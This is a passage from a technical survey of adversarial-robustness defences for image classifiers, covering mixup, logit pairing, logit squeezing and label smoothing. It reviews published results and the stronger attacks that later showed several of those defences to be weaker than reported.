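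Later researchers changed how the images are combined. Manifold mixup averages the activations inside the network instead of the pixels. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and sets the label weights by area. AugMix blends an image with distorted copies of itself. *Puzzle Mix* (Kim, Choo and Song, 2020) uses the network's gradients to find the most informative regions of both images, then shifts and masks the images so that those regions stay visible in the blend. The paper compares all of these under FGSM, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class reduced version of ImageNet. The first two columns of results are for a wide residual network (WRN28-10), and the others are for the smaller PreActResNet18.

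| Training method | CIFAR-100, wide network, clean error | CIFAR-100, wide network, FGSM error | CIFAR-100, smaller network, FGSM error | Tiny-ImageNet, smaller network, FGSM error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.1% | 63.9% | 88.9% | 91.9% |
| Mixup | 18.3% | 56.6% | 70.1% | 88.7% |
| Manifold mixup | 17.4% | 60.7% | 73.1% | 89.3% |
| CutMix | 17.5% | 79.3% | 86.4% | 87.2% |
| AugMix | 20.4% | 55.6% | 77.0% | 90.0% |
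| Puzzle Mix | 16.0% | 63.7% | 79.5% | 92.5% |

Better clean accuracy did not bring better robustness. Puzzle Mix had the lowest clean error on the wide network but was no more robust than ordinary training there. CutMix was 15 points worse than ordinary training on the wide network but the best of the six on Tiny-ImageNet. The original mixup beat ordinary training in all three settings, by 3 to 19 points. Under ordinary training, FGSM error on CIFAR-100 differed by 25 points between the two networks. That change of network and training schedule had a larger effect than any of the mixing methods, so FGSM is an unreliable basis for ranking them.

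Kim and colleagues claim the best robustness of any mixup method, but the results behind that claim come from a version of Puzzle Mix that adds adversarial perturbations to a tenth of the images during training. On CIFAR-100, this version had an error of 47.2% under FGSM and 90.2% under seven-step PGD. A variant that always applied the perturbation at full strength had a lower error under FGSM (43.2%) and a slightly higher one under PGD (91.2%).

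Those networks had at least some adversarial training. *Beyond Accuracy* found that nearly every model without it falls below 10% accuracy under AutoAttack. For networks trained with mixup but no adversarial training, this general finding is a better guide to accuracy under attack than any FGSM score.

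## Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing

Clean logit pairing keeps the labels, adds only random noise to the images, and adds a penalty on the logits of randomly paired images, whereas mixup changes the training examples and keeps the usual loss. Kannan and colleagues first tried it as a control. Their main method paired each image with an adversarial copy of itself, and they wanted to separate the effect of the pairing penalty from that of the adversarial copies. Pairing random clean images worked so well in their tests that they proposed it as a separate defence that needs little computation.

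### The two penalties

Clean logit pairing splits each batch of m images into halves and matches the images across them, so most pairs come from different classes. The loss is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{CE}(x_i,y_i) + \lambda\,\frac{2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m/2}\big\|z(x_i)-z(x_{i+m/2})\big\|_2^2$$

Kannan and colleagues suspected that this worked by making the logits smaller, which would keep the model from becoming overconfident. To test the idea, they dropped the pairs and penalised the size of the logits directly, a method they called logit squeezing:

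$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{CE}(x_i,y_i) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|z(x_i)\big\|_2^2$$

Some later work penalises the length of the logit vector without squaring it. The original experiments with both penalties added Gaussian noise to the training images, and the best pairing results depended on this noise.

The two penalties are almost the same. Let z and z′ be the logits of two images drawn independently, and μ the average logit vector over the data. Independence makes the expected value of z·z′ equal to ‖μ‖², so

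$$\mathbb{E}\|z-z'\|_2^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}\|z\|_2^2 - 2\|\mu\|_2^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}\|z-\mu\|_2^2$$

The right-hand side is twice the total variance of the logits, which is the sum of the variances of all K logits. Squeezing penalises 𝔼‖z‖², which is the total variance plus ‖μ‖². The factor of two only rescales λ. The ‖μ‖² term usually matters little, because adding a constant to every logit changes no probability, and the mean logits tend to be similar across classes when the classes are equally common.

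Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and each image's correct logit exceeds the other nine, which are all equal, by g. Two random images belong to different classes nine times in ten, and the squared distance between their logits is then 2g². The expected pairing penalty is therefore 1.8g², and the squeezing penalty is 0.9g² if each image's logits average zero. Both penalties grow with g, so both discourage confident predictions.

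### The reported robustness

On MNIST, at the standard budget of 0.3, Kannan and colleagues measured 86.4% accuracy under 40-step PGD for logit squeezing and 93.2% for adversarial training. On SVHN, at a budget of 12/255, clean logit pairing had 39.1% accuracy under ten-step PGD and adversarial training had 44.4%. The penalties did slightly better than adversarial training against examples transferred from another model, with 96.8% versus 96.0% on MNIST and 55.8% versus 55.4% on SVHN.

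Clean logit pairing was attractive because it needs no attacks during training. The extra computation is negligible because it depends on the number of logits, not on the size of the network or image. Training with Gaussian noise alone also raised MNIST accuracy under PGD from near zero to about 25%, which Kannan and colleagues took as a sign that other simple changes to training might help. But Gaussian noise imitates an attack poorly, so the improvement could equally have been a sign that the attack was too weak.

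### What shrinking the logits can change

Dividing all of a network's logits by the same positive number does not change which one is largest, so the decision boundaries stay the same. A penalty on logit size can therefore improve robustness only if it also changes the logits' relative sizes.

Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, give a formula that makes this explicit. If the logits were linear in the input, the smallest L∞ perturbation that could change the prediction from the correct class y to class k would be

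$$\varepsilon_L = \frac{z_y - z_k}{\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_k\|_1}$$

The numerator is the gap between the logits, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which a perturbation can close it. Rescaling the logits multiplies both by the same number, so ε_L doesn't change. The formula is reasonably accurate when perturbations are small. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it predicted 54.97% accuracy under a one-step attack, and the measured accuracy was 56.22%. For an adversarially trained MNIST network, its prediction of 56.73% was much too low, as the measured accuracy was 95.25%.

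However, a penalty can do more than rescale the logits. In *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026) studied linear classifiers with two classes, where the direction of the weight vector determines accuracy and its length sets only the scale of the logits. In their experiments, even a small squared-logit penalty changed the direction abruptly, while strengthening it further changed the length a great deal and the direction much less. For Gaussian data, they prove that the penalty leads to Fisher's linear discriminant, the direction that best separates the class averages relative to the spread within each class.

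A logit penalty can improve accuracy on new data, but that doesn't show that it makes a model robust to attack. On data that a linear classifier can separate, training without a penalty tends towards the maximum-margin boundary, which is as far as possible from its nearest training point in Euclidean distance. A logit penalty moves the classifier away from that boundary, so in this simple setting it can only reduce the smallest Euclidean perturbation that makes the model misclassify a training point.

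### Larger steps and more restarts

Mosbach and colleagues tested whether the robustness was real. They trained their own clean pairing and squeezing models with Gaussian noise, because Kannan and colleagues had not released theirs, and attacked these models on 1,000 test images from each dataset. They first ran PGD over a grid of step sizes and step counts, then repeated the attack from many random starting points.

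The usual MNIST attack setting, 40 steps of 2.55 brightness levels each, turned out to be a poor choice. The allowed range for each pixel is 153 levels wide, but 40 such steps can cover at most 102, so an attack that starts on the wrong side may never reach the other. With steps of 50 levels, an attack can cross the range in about three steps and jump over small bumps in the loss.

In the table, the default attack is 40 steps of 2.55 on MNIST and 10 steps of 2 on the other datasets. The longer attack is 200 steps of 50 on MNIST and 400 steps of 4 on the other datasets. The last column shows results with 10,000 restarts on MNIST and 100 on the other datasets. The budget is 76.5 levels for MNIST and 16 for the other datasets. The Tiny ImageNet attacks target a random wrong class.

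| Dataset and training | Clean | Default PGD | Longer PGD, one start | Longer PGD, many restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pairing | 98.8% | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, squeezing | 98.8% | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 98.9% | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, pairing | 73.9% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, squeezing | 81.7% | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 65.7% | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
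| Tiny ImageNet, pairing | 48.5% | 12.2% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, squeezing | 49.4% | 12.8% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 41.2% | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing appeared 11 percentage points more accurate than adversarial training under the default attack, but it was 5 points less accurate under the strongest attack. On Tiny ImageNet, an ordinary network kept 0.4% accuracy under attack, while networks trained with the two penalties kept 0.7% and 0.8%, a gain of three or four images in a thousand.

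The squeezing model's accuracy under the default MNIST attack was 70.6%, well below the 86.4% that Kannan and colleagues had reported, so their original model may have been somewhat stronger. Mosbach and colleagues also did not test SVHN. Still, there is little reason to trust either of the original figures after a drop from 70.6% to 5.0%, when adversarial training lost only 7 points.

Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss that PGD reached from each of 10,000 starting points around single MNIST digits to see why restarts mattered so much. They marked a loss of −ln(0.1), or about 2.3. Any loss above that value guarantees that the attack has succeeded, because the correct class has a probability below 0.1 and one of the other nine must have a higher one. For some digits on the pairing model, only a few starting points led to a loss above the mark. If one start in a thousand works, an attack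 with 100 random starts succeeds about 10% of the time, and one with 10,000 almost always succeeds.

Their plots of the loss suggest a cause. Around many images, the loss of the pairing and squeezing models has numerous separate peaks, and PGD tends to climb the nearest one, which may not be high enough to change the prediction. This is a form of gradient masking, but it differs from the kind caused by very large logits because the gradients do not vanish.

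An attack that uses no exact gradients can have the same problem. SPSA, which estimates a gradient from the model's outputs at randomly perturbed inputs, left pairing at 44.8% accuracy and squeezing at 54.1% on MNIST in a single run. *Square Attack* (2019) introduced the random search later included in AutoAttack, which changes square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. On the same models, one run of at most 20,000 queries left pairing at 6.1% and squeezing at 2.6% on MNIST, and at 0.2% and 7.2% on CIFAR-10. This attack uses only the model's scores, yet on the MNIST squeezing model it did better than PGD with 10,000 restarts, which could take up to two million gradient computations per image.

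### Label smoothing as a logit penalty

Some researchers continued to defend logit regularisation, often in the form of label smoothing. The two are closely related. If the smoothed label spreads a share α of the probability evenly over all K classes, and z̄ is the average of an image's logits, the loss becomes

$$\mathrm{CE}_{\text{smooth}}(x,y) = \mathrm{CE}(x,y) + \alpha\,(z_y - \bar{z})$$

Label smoothing penalises the correct logit's lead over the average logit. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) derives a similar equivalence to a logit penalty for a whole family of smoothing methods. Unlike logit squeezing, label smoothing constrains only the differences between logits, so the logits themselves can be arbitrarily large.

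Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on clean images with heavy label smoothing. It kept 41.7% accuracy under ten-step PGD at a budget of 0.03, just under 8/255, while an adversarially trained network kept 46.1%. Its clean accuracy was 86.9%, 11 points higher than the adversarially trained network's.

With a smoothing strength of 0.75, the label gives the correct class a probability of 0.25 and each of the others 0.083. The best logit gap is then ln 3, or about 1.1. Summers and Dinneen found that smoothing reduced the range of the network's logits from 20 to roughly 1.2, as intended.

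Label smoothing had done much less for robustness. Accuracy fell to 34.4% after 20 steps of PGD and 7.2% after 1,000, while the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell only from 45.3% to 45.2% between those points. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with label smoothing was 0.2% after 20 steps. On SVHN, with the same budget and step size that Kannan and colleagues had used, it was 4.4% after 10 steps and 1.3% after 20. Summers and Dinneen, who favoured logit regularisation, concluded that label smoothing mainly makes adversarial examples harder to find. They still considered it useful against transferred attacks, where accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 60.8% even after 1,000 steps on the source model.

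### Adding noise

Shafahi and colleagues, who claimed the most for these penalties, noticed that adversarial training shrinks the gap between logits but shrinks the denominator of ε_L even more. They asked whether shrinking the logits directly would have the same effect. Without noise, it did not. On MNIST, 40-step PGD reduced the accuracy of models trained with either label smoothing or logit squeezing to 0%.

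With Gaussian noise added in training, the best label-smoothed MNIST model kept 83.6% accuracy under attack, while models trained with noise but neither penalty kept at most about 14%. On CIFAR-10, strong squeezing with a noise level of 20 (on the 0-to-255 scale) kept 52.55% accuracy under 20-step PGD at a budget of 8, compared with 45.84% for adversarial training. The squeezed model's clean accuracy was 92.68%. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that a penalty applied only to clean images controls the model's behaviour only at those images, and that noise extends the effect to nearby inputs.

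But random noise typically moves a model's score much less than an attack can. For a score with gradient g, noise of standard deviation σ typically moves the score by σ‖g‖₂, while an L∞ attack with budget ε can move it by ε‖g‖₁. If the entries of g roughly follow a bell curve, ‖g‖₁ is about 44 times ‖g‖₂ for a CIFAR-10 image. With ε = 8 and σ = 20, the attack can then move the score about 18 times as far as the noise typically does, even though the noise changes most pixels by more. A model can therefore be very stable under the noise it trained on and still have adversarial examples well within the attack's budget.

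Shafahi and colleagues did try stronger attacks on one of their squeezed models. With an attack on the logit gap, more steps steadily lowered its accuracy:

| PGD steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20 | 49.73% |
| 40 | 45.33% |
| 100 | 42.36% |
| 400 | 41.58% |
| 1,000 | 40.94% |

They acknowledge that at 1,000 steps the model is less robust than the adversarially trained one. Nine restarts of an attack on the cross-entropy lowered accuracy only from 52.3% to 49.86%, an unlimited perturbation budget brought it to zero, and plots of the loss around eight images looked smooth. They took these checks as evidence against gradient masking. However, they varied the number of steps and restarts separately, while Mosbach and colleagues saw the sharpest falls in accuracy when they combined long runs with many restarts. The squeezed CIFAR-10 model that fell to 1.7% in those tests had a different penalty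 and noise level and faced twice the perturbation budget, so its result does not directly refute the 40.94%. Still, that figure is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the true value is probably well below it.

### Gradients that point the wrong way

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, identified another way label smoothing can make an attack fail, which more restarts do not easily fix. To change a prediction, an attacker has to raise the largest wrong logit above the correct one. The gradient of the difference between them has two parts, one that raises the wrong logit and one that lowers the correct logit. If the second part is much larger, PGD follows it even when the wrong logit falls too and the prediction never changes. A successful perturbation may lie in the opposite direction.

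Ma and colleagues argue that label smoothing encourages this imbalance because it trains the model to give all the wrong classes equal scores, which flattens the gradients of those scores. Logit squeezing also favours equal logits for the wrong classes, so it may have a similar effect, but they did not test squeezing.

Their attack spends its first 20 steps on only one of the two parts, alternating between them from one restart to the next, and then spends 80 steps on the full difference. They ran it on CIFAR-10 networks with and without a smoothing strength of 0.5, at a budget of 8/255:

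| Training | FGSM | PGD | Ma and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.41% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, with label smoothing | 48.09% | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 56.88% | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial, with label smoothing | 59.10% | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Label smoothing showed a spurious 10.86% accuracy even against PGD with 100 steps and five restarts, more than many published defences were tested against. It also appeared to add almost six points to the accuracy of adversarial training, but that gain disappeared under the stronger attack.

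## Adversarial logit pairing

Adversarial logit pairing penalises differences between a model's logits for an image and for an adversarially perturbed copy of it, so the penalty applies within the region an attacker searches. Kannan and colleagues reported a sevenfold gain in accuracy under attack on ImageNet, where earlier defences had failed almost completely. Within months, other researchers had reduced the accuracy of a model trained this way to less than 1%. In later tests, adding pairing to adversarial training sometimes raised accuracy under attack by a few percentage points and sometimes made no difference.

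### The loss and the reason for it

The method starts from a form of adversarial training that uses equal numbers of clean and perturbed images. Kannan and colleagues preferred this mixture to perturbed images alone because it gave better results and helped to keep clean accuracy. Let x̃_i be the copy of image x_i that the attack produces during training. For a batch of m clean images, the loss is

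$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[\mathrm{CE}(x_i,y_i)+\mathrm{CE}(\tilde{x}_i,y_i)\Big] + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|z(x_i)-z(\tilde{x}_i)\big\|_2^2$$

Ordinary adversarial training gives a cat picture and its perturbed copy the same label, "cat", but its loss doesn't use the fact that the copy came from that particular picture. Kannan and colleagues argue that the logit pairing penalty adds this information and pushes the network towards features that survive the perturbation, such as the position of the ears. They also compare the penalty to distillation, in which one model trains on the outputs of another. Here the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images guide each other.

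A simple inequality gives another reason to expect some benefit. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is never longer than √2, so

$$\mathrm{CE}(\tilde{x},y) \le \mathrm{CE}(x,y) + \sqrt{2}\,\big\|z(x)-z(\tilde{x})\big\|_2$$

A network with a low loss on the clean image and nearly the same logits on the adversarial copy must also have a low loss on that copy. But this holds only for the copy found by the training attack. That attack searches for a high cross-entropy rather than the largest distance between logits, so the penalty may miss the perturbations that change the logits most.

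Like the penalty in clean logit pairing, this penalty depends on the scale of the logits. Suppose the logits are 5, 2 and 1 on a clean image and 3, 4 and 1 on its adversarial copy, which the network misclassifies. The squared distance is 8. Dividing every logit by ten reduces it to 0.08, but the network still misclassifies the copy. Only the cross-entropy terms in the loss discourage the network from reducing the penalty in this way.

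The reported gains on small datasets were modest. Pairing raised accuracy under 40-step PGD on MNIST from 93.2% to 96.4%, and under ten-step PGD on SVHN from 44.4% to 46.9%. It also lowered clean accuracy on SVHN by 0.7 points. Any weight λ between about 0.2 and 1 worked on MNIST, while weights above 2 on SVHN gave no improvement over adversarial training alone.

### The ImageNet claim

Multi-step adversarial training had not previously worked on ImageNet, partly because every attack step adds a full gradient computation. Kannan and colleagues trained an InceptionV3 network on 53 GPUs for about six days. They used targeted attacks in both training and testing. The tests covered eight kinds of attack, with a total perturbation of up to 16/255 and at most ten steps of up to 2/255 each. The table shows each network's worst result across all the attacks.

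| Training | White-box, top-1 accuracy | White-box, top-5 accuracy | Transferred, top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.7% | 4.4% | – |
| Ensemble adversarial training (Tramèr and colleagues) | 1.3% | 6.5% | 47.1% |
| Earlier adversarial training (Kurakin and colleagues) | 1.5% | 5.5% | – |
| Half clean, half perturbed | 3.9% | 10.3% | 36.5% |
| The same, with pairing | 27.9% | 55.4% | 46.7% |

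The abstract gives the improvement as "from 1.5% to 27.9%", but the 3.9% in the fourth row is the fairer baseline because that network differs only in lacking the penalty. A ResNet-101 trained with pairing reached 30.2%. Clean accuracy was 72%, which Kannan and colleagues describe as a slight dip.

These figures lack one of the usual signs of gradient masking, since white-box attacks succeeded more often than transferred ones. But the attacks were short and had the same weakness as the default MNIST attack on clean pairing. Ten steps of 2 can move a pixel by only 20 brightness levels, while a budget of 16 in either direction allows a range of 32. Kannan and colleagues warned that nobody had proved that the true robustness was close to what they measured, and that later attacks might do better.

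They also built adversarial examples on a network trained with pairing and transferred them to the one trained by Tramèr and colleagues. That network's accuracy under transferred attacks, previously reported as 66.6%, fell to 47.1%. This result does not depend on whether pairing works, because a network can be a good source of transferable examples without being robust itself.

### The attack on the released model

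Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked a network that the defence's developers had released with their code. They first ran the released evaluation script with 100 PGD steps instead of the default 20, which already lowered accuracy sharply. They then wrote their own version of PGD and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. At the original budget of 16/255, targeted attacks reduced accuracy to 0.6% and made the network predict the attacker's chosen class for 98.6% of images. Untargeted attacks reduced accuracy to 0.1%. An ordinary network also had roughly 0% accuracy at that budget, so the defence had slowed the attack but not made it less successful.

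Engstrom and colleagues made three criticisms of the method:

- **Clean images in the loss.** Mądry and colleagues minimise the loss only on the worst perturbation the attack can find. Adversarial logit pairing also minimises the loss on unperturbed images, so it no longer solves the same min-max problem.
- **Targeted perturbations in training.** The inner maximisation should find whichever perturbation raises the loss most. A targeted attack aims for one wrong class and may settle on a less damaging change. Athalye and colleagues had recommended targeted attacks for testing ImageNet models, but not for training them.
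- **A bumpy loss surface.** Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss along the sign of the gradient and along a random direction. Close to some images, the loss was lower and more uneven than for an ordinary network. PGD needed more steps to succeed, which explains why short attacks had made the defence look strong.

The developers accepted the result but replied privately that the figures in their paper came from other models, which they had not released and were still investigating. The objection has some substance, because the published results were for InceptionV3 and ResNet-101, whereas the attacked network was a ResNet-50 for ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, according to the attack's code repository, *adversarial logit pairing analysis*. Mosbach and colleagues add that this network was trained on clean images plus the penalty, without the cross-entropy on perturbed copies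 that the developers' paper mainly recommends.

The 0.6% was therefore not measured directly on the model behind the 27.9%. But the original evidence for the 27.9% comes from attacks with at most ten steps, and Engstrom and colleagues showed that such attacks can reveal little about a closely related network. Without the unreleased models, or a longer attack on them, there is no good reason to rely on the higher figure.

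### Retraining on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Mosbach and colleagues trained their own networks with and without the penalty, so their tests were not limited to one released model. They also varied whether the cross-entropy was computed on clean images only, an equal mix of clean and perturbed images, or perturbed images only. In the clean-only setting, the perturbed copies affected training only through the pairing penalty.

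Their strongest attacks were the ones that had defeated clean logit pairing, at the same budgets.

| Dataset | Images in the cross-entropy | Clean accuracy, no pairing | Clean accuracy, pairing | Under attack, no pairing | Under attack, pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clean only | 99.2% | 98.5% | 0.0% | 88.9% |
| MNIST | Half and half | 99.1% | 98.3% | 88.2% | 89.9% |
| MNIST | Perturbed only | 98.9% | 98.4% | 88.0% | 85.7% |
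| CIFAR-10 | Clean only | 83.0% | 71.5% | 0.0% | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Half and half | 73.8% | 70.4% | 7.3% | 10.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Perturbed only | 65.7% | 65.7% | 6.7% | 6.4% |

In the rows with clean images only, which are the most informative about the penalty, it raised accuracy under attack from zero to 88.9% on MNIST and to 10.7% on CIFAR-10. These accuracies are about as high as those for any form of adversarial training in the table. Under the same attacks, accuracy with clean pairing or logit squeezing had fallen to 5% or less. A penalty on pairs can evidently provide some robustness when the pairs include adversarial examples.

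These results also weaken the criticism about clean images in the loss. If the penalty keeps the logits close at the worst perturbation, the inequality above limits the adversarial loss even though the perturbed copy has no label of its own. TRADES, a later method with a better record, has the same structure.

Adding the penalty to the equal mix raised accuracy by 1.7 points on MNIST and 3.2 on CIFAR-10. Each figure comes from 1,000 test images and has a sampling error of about one point, so the MNIST gain could be chance. The CIFAR-10 gain is less likely to be chance, although both accuracies are very low. When the cross-entropy used only perturbed images, pairing lowered accuracy under attack on both datasets. The penalty may be most useful when training includes clean images, which would otherwise let the network treat clean and perturbed inputs differently.

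The shape of the loss surface did not reliably predict these results. For the MNIST network with clean images only in the cross-entropy, the loss often had a local peak at the clean image itself, which makes it hard to start a gradient attack there. Yet the network kept 88.9% accuracy after 10,000 random starts. The corresponding CIFAR-10 network had smoother surfaces, and 100 restarts lowered its accuracy only from 11.7% to 10.7%. An uneven surface is a reason to try stronger attacks, but it doesn't prove that a model has no robustness. Mosbach and colleagues also leave open whether the remaining gains are real or come from attacks that still fail to find the best perturbation.

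### How the training perturbations are made

Mosbach and colleagues also tested a Tiny ImageNet model released by the defence's developers, which was trained on full ImageNet and then fine-tuned on the smaller dataset. Its training applied the cross-entropy loss only to clean images and used perturbations that targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. The model's accuracy was 31.8% under a ten-step attack, 10.0% under a single run of 400 steps, and 3.6% under 100 such runs.

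They then trained more networks to see how much these choices mattered. The next table shows accuracy after 100 runs of 400 steps, with either a random wrong class or the least likely class as the attacker's target.

| Images in the cross-entropy | Training attack | Pairing | Clean accuracy | Random target | Least likely target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | Untargeted | Yes | 53.3% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
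| Clean only | Least likely class | Yes | 51.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Half and half | Untargeted | No | 54.7% | 17.9% | 15.5% |
| Half and half | Untargeted | Yes | 37.4% | 20.1% | 22.2% |
| Half and half | Least likely class | No | 46.3% | 9.4% | 13.3% |
| Half and half | Least likely class | Yes | 45.2% | 13.5% | 17.4% |
| Perturbed only | Untargeted | No | 19.6% | 12.5% | 13.2% |
| Perturbed only | Least likely class | No | 41.2% | 16.3% | 21.8% |
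| Perturbed only | Least likely class | Yes | 37.0% | 16.5% | 19.7% |

With the equal mix, the choice of training attack mattered more than pairing. Without pairing, switching from targeted to untargeted training perturbations raised accuracy under random-target attacks from 9.4% to 17.9%. Adding the pairing penalty to the targeted version raised it only to 13.5%.

This is probably because a perturbation towards the least likely class covers only one of many ways to change the prediction. Tiny ImageNet has 199 wrong classes for each image. Training keeps the logits steady along the path to one of them, so an attacker who targets a different class may find a path that training did not cover.

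Mosbach and colleagues take the comparison as support for the criticism of targeted training. The equal-mix results support that criticism, but with training on perturbed images alone, the untargeted version was less accurate under attack than the targeted one (12.5% against 16.3%), and its clean accuracy fell to 19.6%. At a budget of 16/255, untargeted perturbations may have been too hard for the network to learn from without clean images.

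Pairing reduced clean accuracy most in the setup where it produced the highest accuracy under attack. In the untargeted equal mix, it raised accuracy by 2.2 points under random-target attacks and 6.7 under least-likely-target attacks, but lowered clean accuracy by 17.3 points. When added to training on targeted perturbations alone, it raised accuracy by 0.2 points under random-target attacks, but lowered it by 2.1 points under least-likely-target attacks and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points.

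The gap between 3.9% and 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet did not reappear here either. The half-and-half networks with least-likely-class perturbations, which are closest to the original recipe, kept 25.1% accuracy under a ten-step attack without pairing and 26.3% with it. Tiny ImageNet is an easier dataset, with a fifth as many classes, so the two comparisons need not agree exactly. Still, these results suggest that the original baseline was unusually weak.

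### Results under AutoAttack

*Adaptive Adversarial Logits Pairing* (2020) claims to improve on the original method by nearly one point under several attacks and by nearly two under 100-step PGD. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019) used pairing outside the adversarial setting, as a baseline on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, because Hendrycks and Dietterich had recommended it for that purpose.

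More recently, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the original penalty under AutoAttack in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*. They used the standard budget of 8/255 and ten-step PGD during training. The table compares pairing with ordinary adversarial training. The ResNet18 results are from the checkpoint that did best under 20-step PGD, and the wide network is a WRN-32-10.

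| Dataset and network | Clean, no pairing | Clean, pairing | 20-step PGD, no pairing | 20-step PGD, pairing | AutoAttack, no pairing | AutoAttack, pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 84.28% | 79.74% | 50.29% | 52.37% | 46.33% | 46.13% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 86.87% | 84.18% | 48.77% | 53.55% | 47.78% | 49.68% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 58.48% | 57.29% | 28.36% | 28.12% | 23.85% | 23.57% |
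| CIFAR-100, wide | 59.30% | 58.11% | 28.13% | 28.59% | 23.99% | 24.45% |
| SVHN, ResNet18 | 93.85% | 92.54% | 59.01% | 59.13% | 43.02% | 45.67% |

Pairing lowered clean accuracy in every row, by 1.2 to 4.5 points. Its effect on accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 2.7. On CIFAR-10, the gain from pairing was 2 to 3 points larger under PGD than under AutoAttack, a difference that exceeds the improvements claimed for the adaptive version. On SVHN, by contrast, nearly all of the gain appeared only under AutoAttack. TRADES did better than pairing in all five comparisons under AutoAttack, by 0.3 to 2.3 points.

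Pairing also reduced the loss of robustness late in training, when adversarially trained networks begin to overfit. On SVHN, accuracy under AutoAttack at the end of training was 42.41% with pairing and 38.66% without. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, pairing raised the ResNet18 networks' final accuracy under attack by 0.5 and 0.9 points, although it had not helped their best checkpoints.

### Matching directions instead of distances

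Liu and colleagues think that forcing the logits themselves to match is too demanding, because clean and perturbed images have different distributions. They propose to compare the logits only after scaling each vector to length 1:

$$(1-p_y)\,\left\|\frac{z(x)}{\|z(x)\|_2}-\frac{z(\tilde{x})}{\|z(\tilde{x})\|_2}\right\|_2^2$$

The factor 1 − p_y gives more weight to clean images that the network classifies with less confidence. For the logits 5, 2, 1 and 3, 4, 1, the squared distance after scaling is about 0.28, and dividing both vectors by ten does not change it. The network can therefore no longer reduce the distance by shrinking its logits, but in principle it can still reduce it by adding a large constant to all of them. Adding 100 to every logit leaves the predictions unchanged but reduces the squared distance to about 0.0003.

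Along with this penalty, they averaged the network's parameters with those from earlier epochs. The averaging helps other methods too, so penalties can be compared fairly only when all the networks use it. The figures below are for the wide network under AutoAttack.

| Penalty, with parameter averaging | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.35% | 29.47% |
| Original pairing | 52.35% | 28.94% |
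| Pairing after scaling | 53.83% | 30.07% |

Scaling improved on the original penalty by 1.5 and 1.1 points and raised clean accuracy by 1.7 and 1.8 points. On CIFAR-100, the original penalty was slightly worse than no penalty. TRADES with the same averaging reached 53.73% on CIFAR-10 and 29.25% on CIFAR-100, so scaled pairing had no meaningful lead on CIFAR-10 and a small one on CIFAR-100.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) also compares the directions of logit vectors, using the cosine of the angle between them. The network has one mode that weakens the activations an attack exploits and another that strengthens them. A contrastive loss pulls together the clean and perturbed logits from the first mode and pushes them away from those of the second. This goes some way towards Kannan and colleagues' suggestion to pair features inside the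 network, but the loss still acts on the logits. Like the other recent methods, this one does not rely on pairing alone. It adds the loss to adversarial training, TRADES or a related method that treats misclassified examples separately.

### Pairing against attacks not seen in training

The clearest gains from pairing in recent work are against kinds of attack that training did not include. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, consider a defender who meets new attacks over time and has to update a model without losing its earlier robustness. Their penalty is the largest distance between clean and perturbed logits:

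$$\lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\;\max_{\tilde{x}\in C(x_i)}\big\|z(\tilde{x})-z(x_i)\big\|_2$$

C(x_i) is the set of inputs that the attack can reach from x_i. Unlike the original method, this one searches for the perturbation that changes the logits most. In practice, the search takes only one step, to save time.

The argument for the penalty extends the earlier inequality. If each of two attacks can move the logits only a short distance from their clean values, neither can raise the loss much above the clean loss, so the two adversarial losses must be close. Dai and colleagues prove a version with an extra term for the limited number of samples. Their result requires the loss to be bounded and to change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the logits. Cross-entropy meets the second condition but is unbounded in general. The error rate is bounded but fails the second condition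 because it jumps when the prediction changes. The theorem is therefore better read as motivation for the penalty than as a guarantee of accuracy.

They trained wide networks on CIFAR-10 against perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 0.5, then tested them on that attack and three others, including one that moves pixels and one that changes colours.

| Test | No penalty | With penalty (λ = 1) |
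|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 91.17% | 89.43% |
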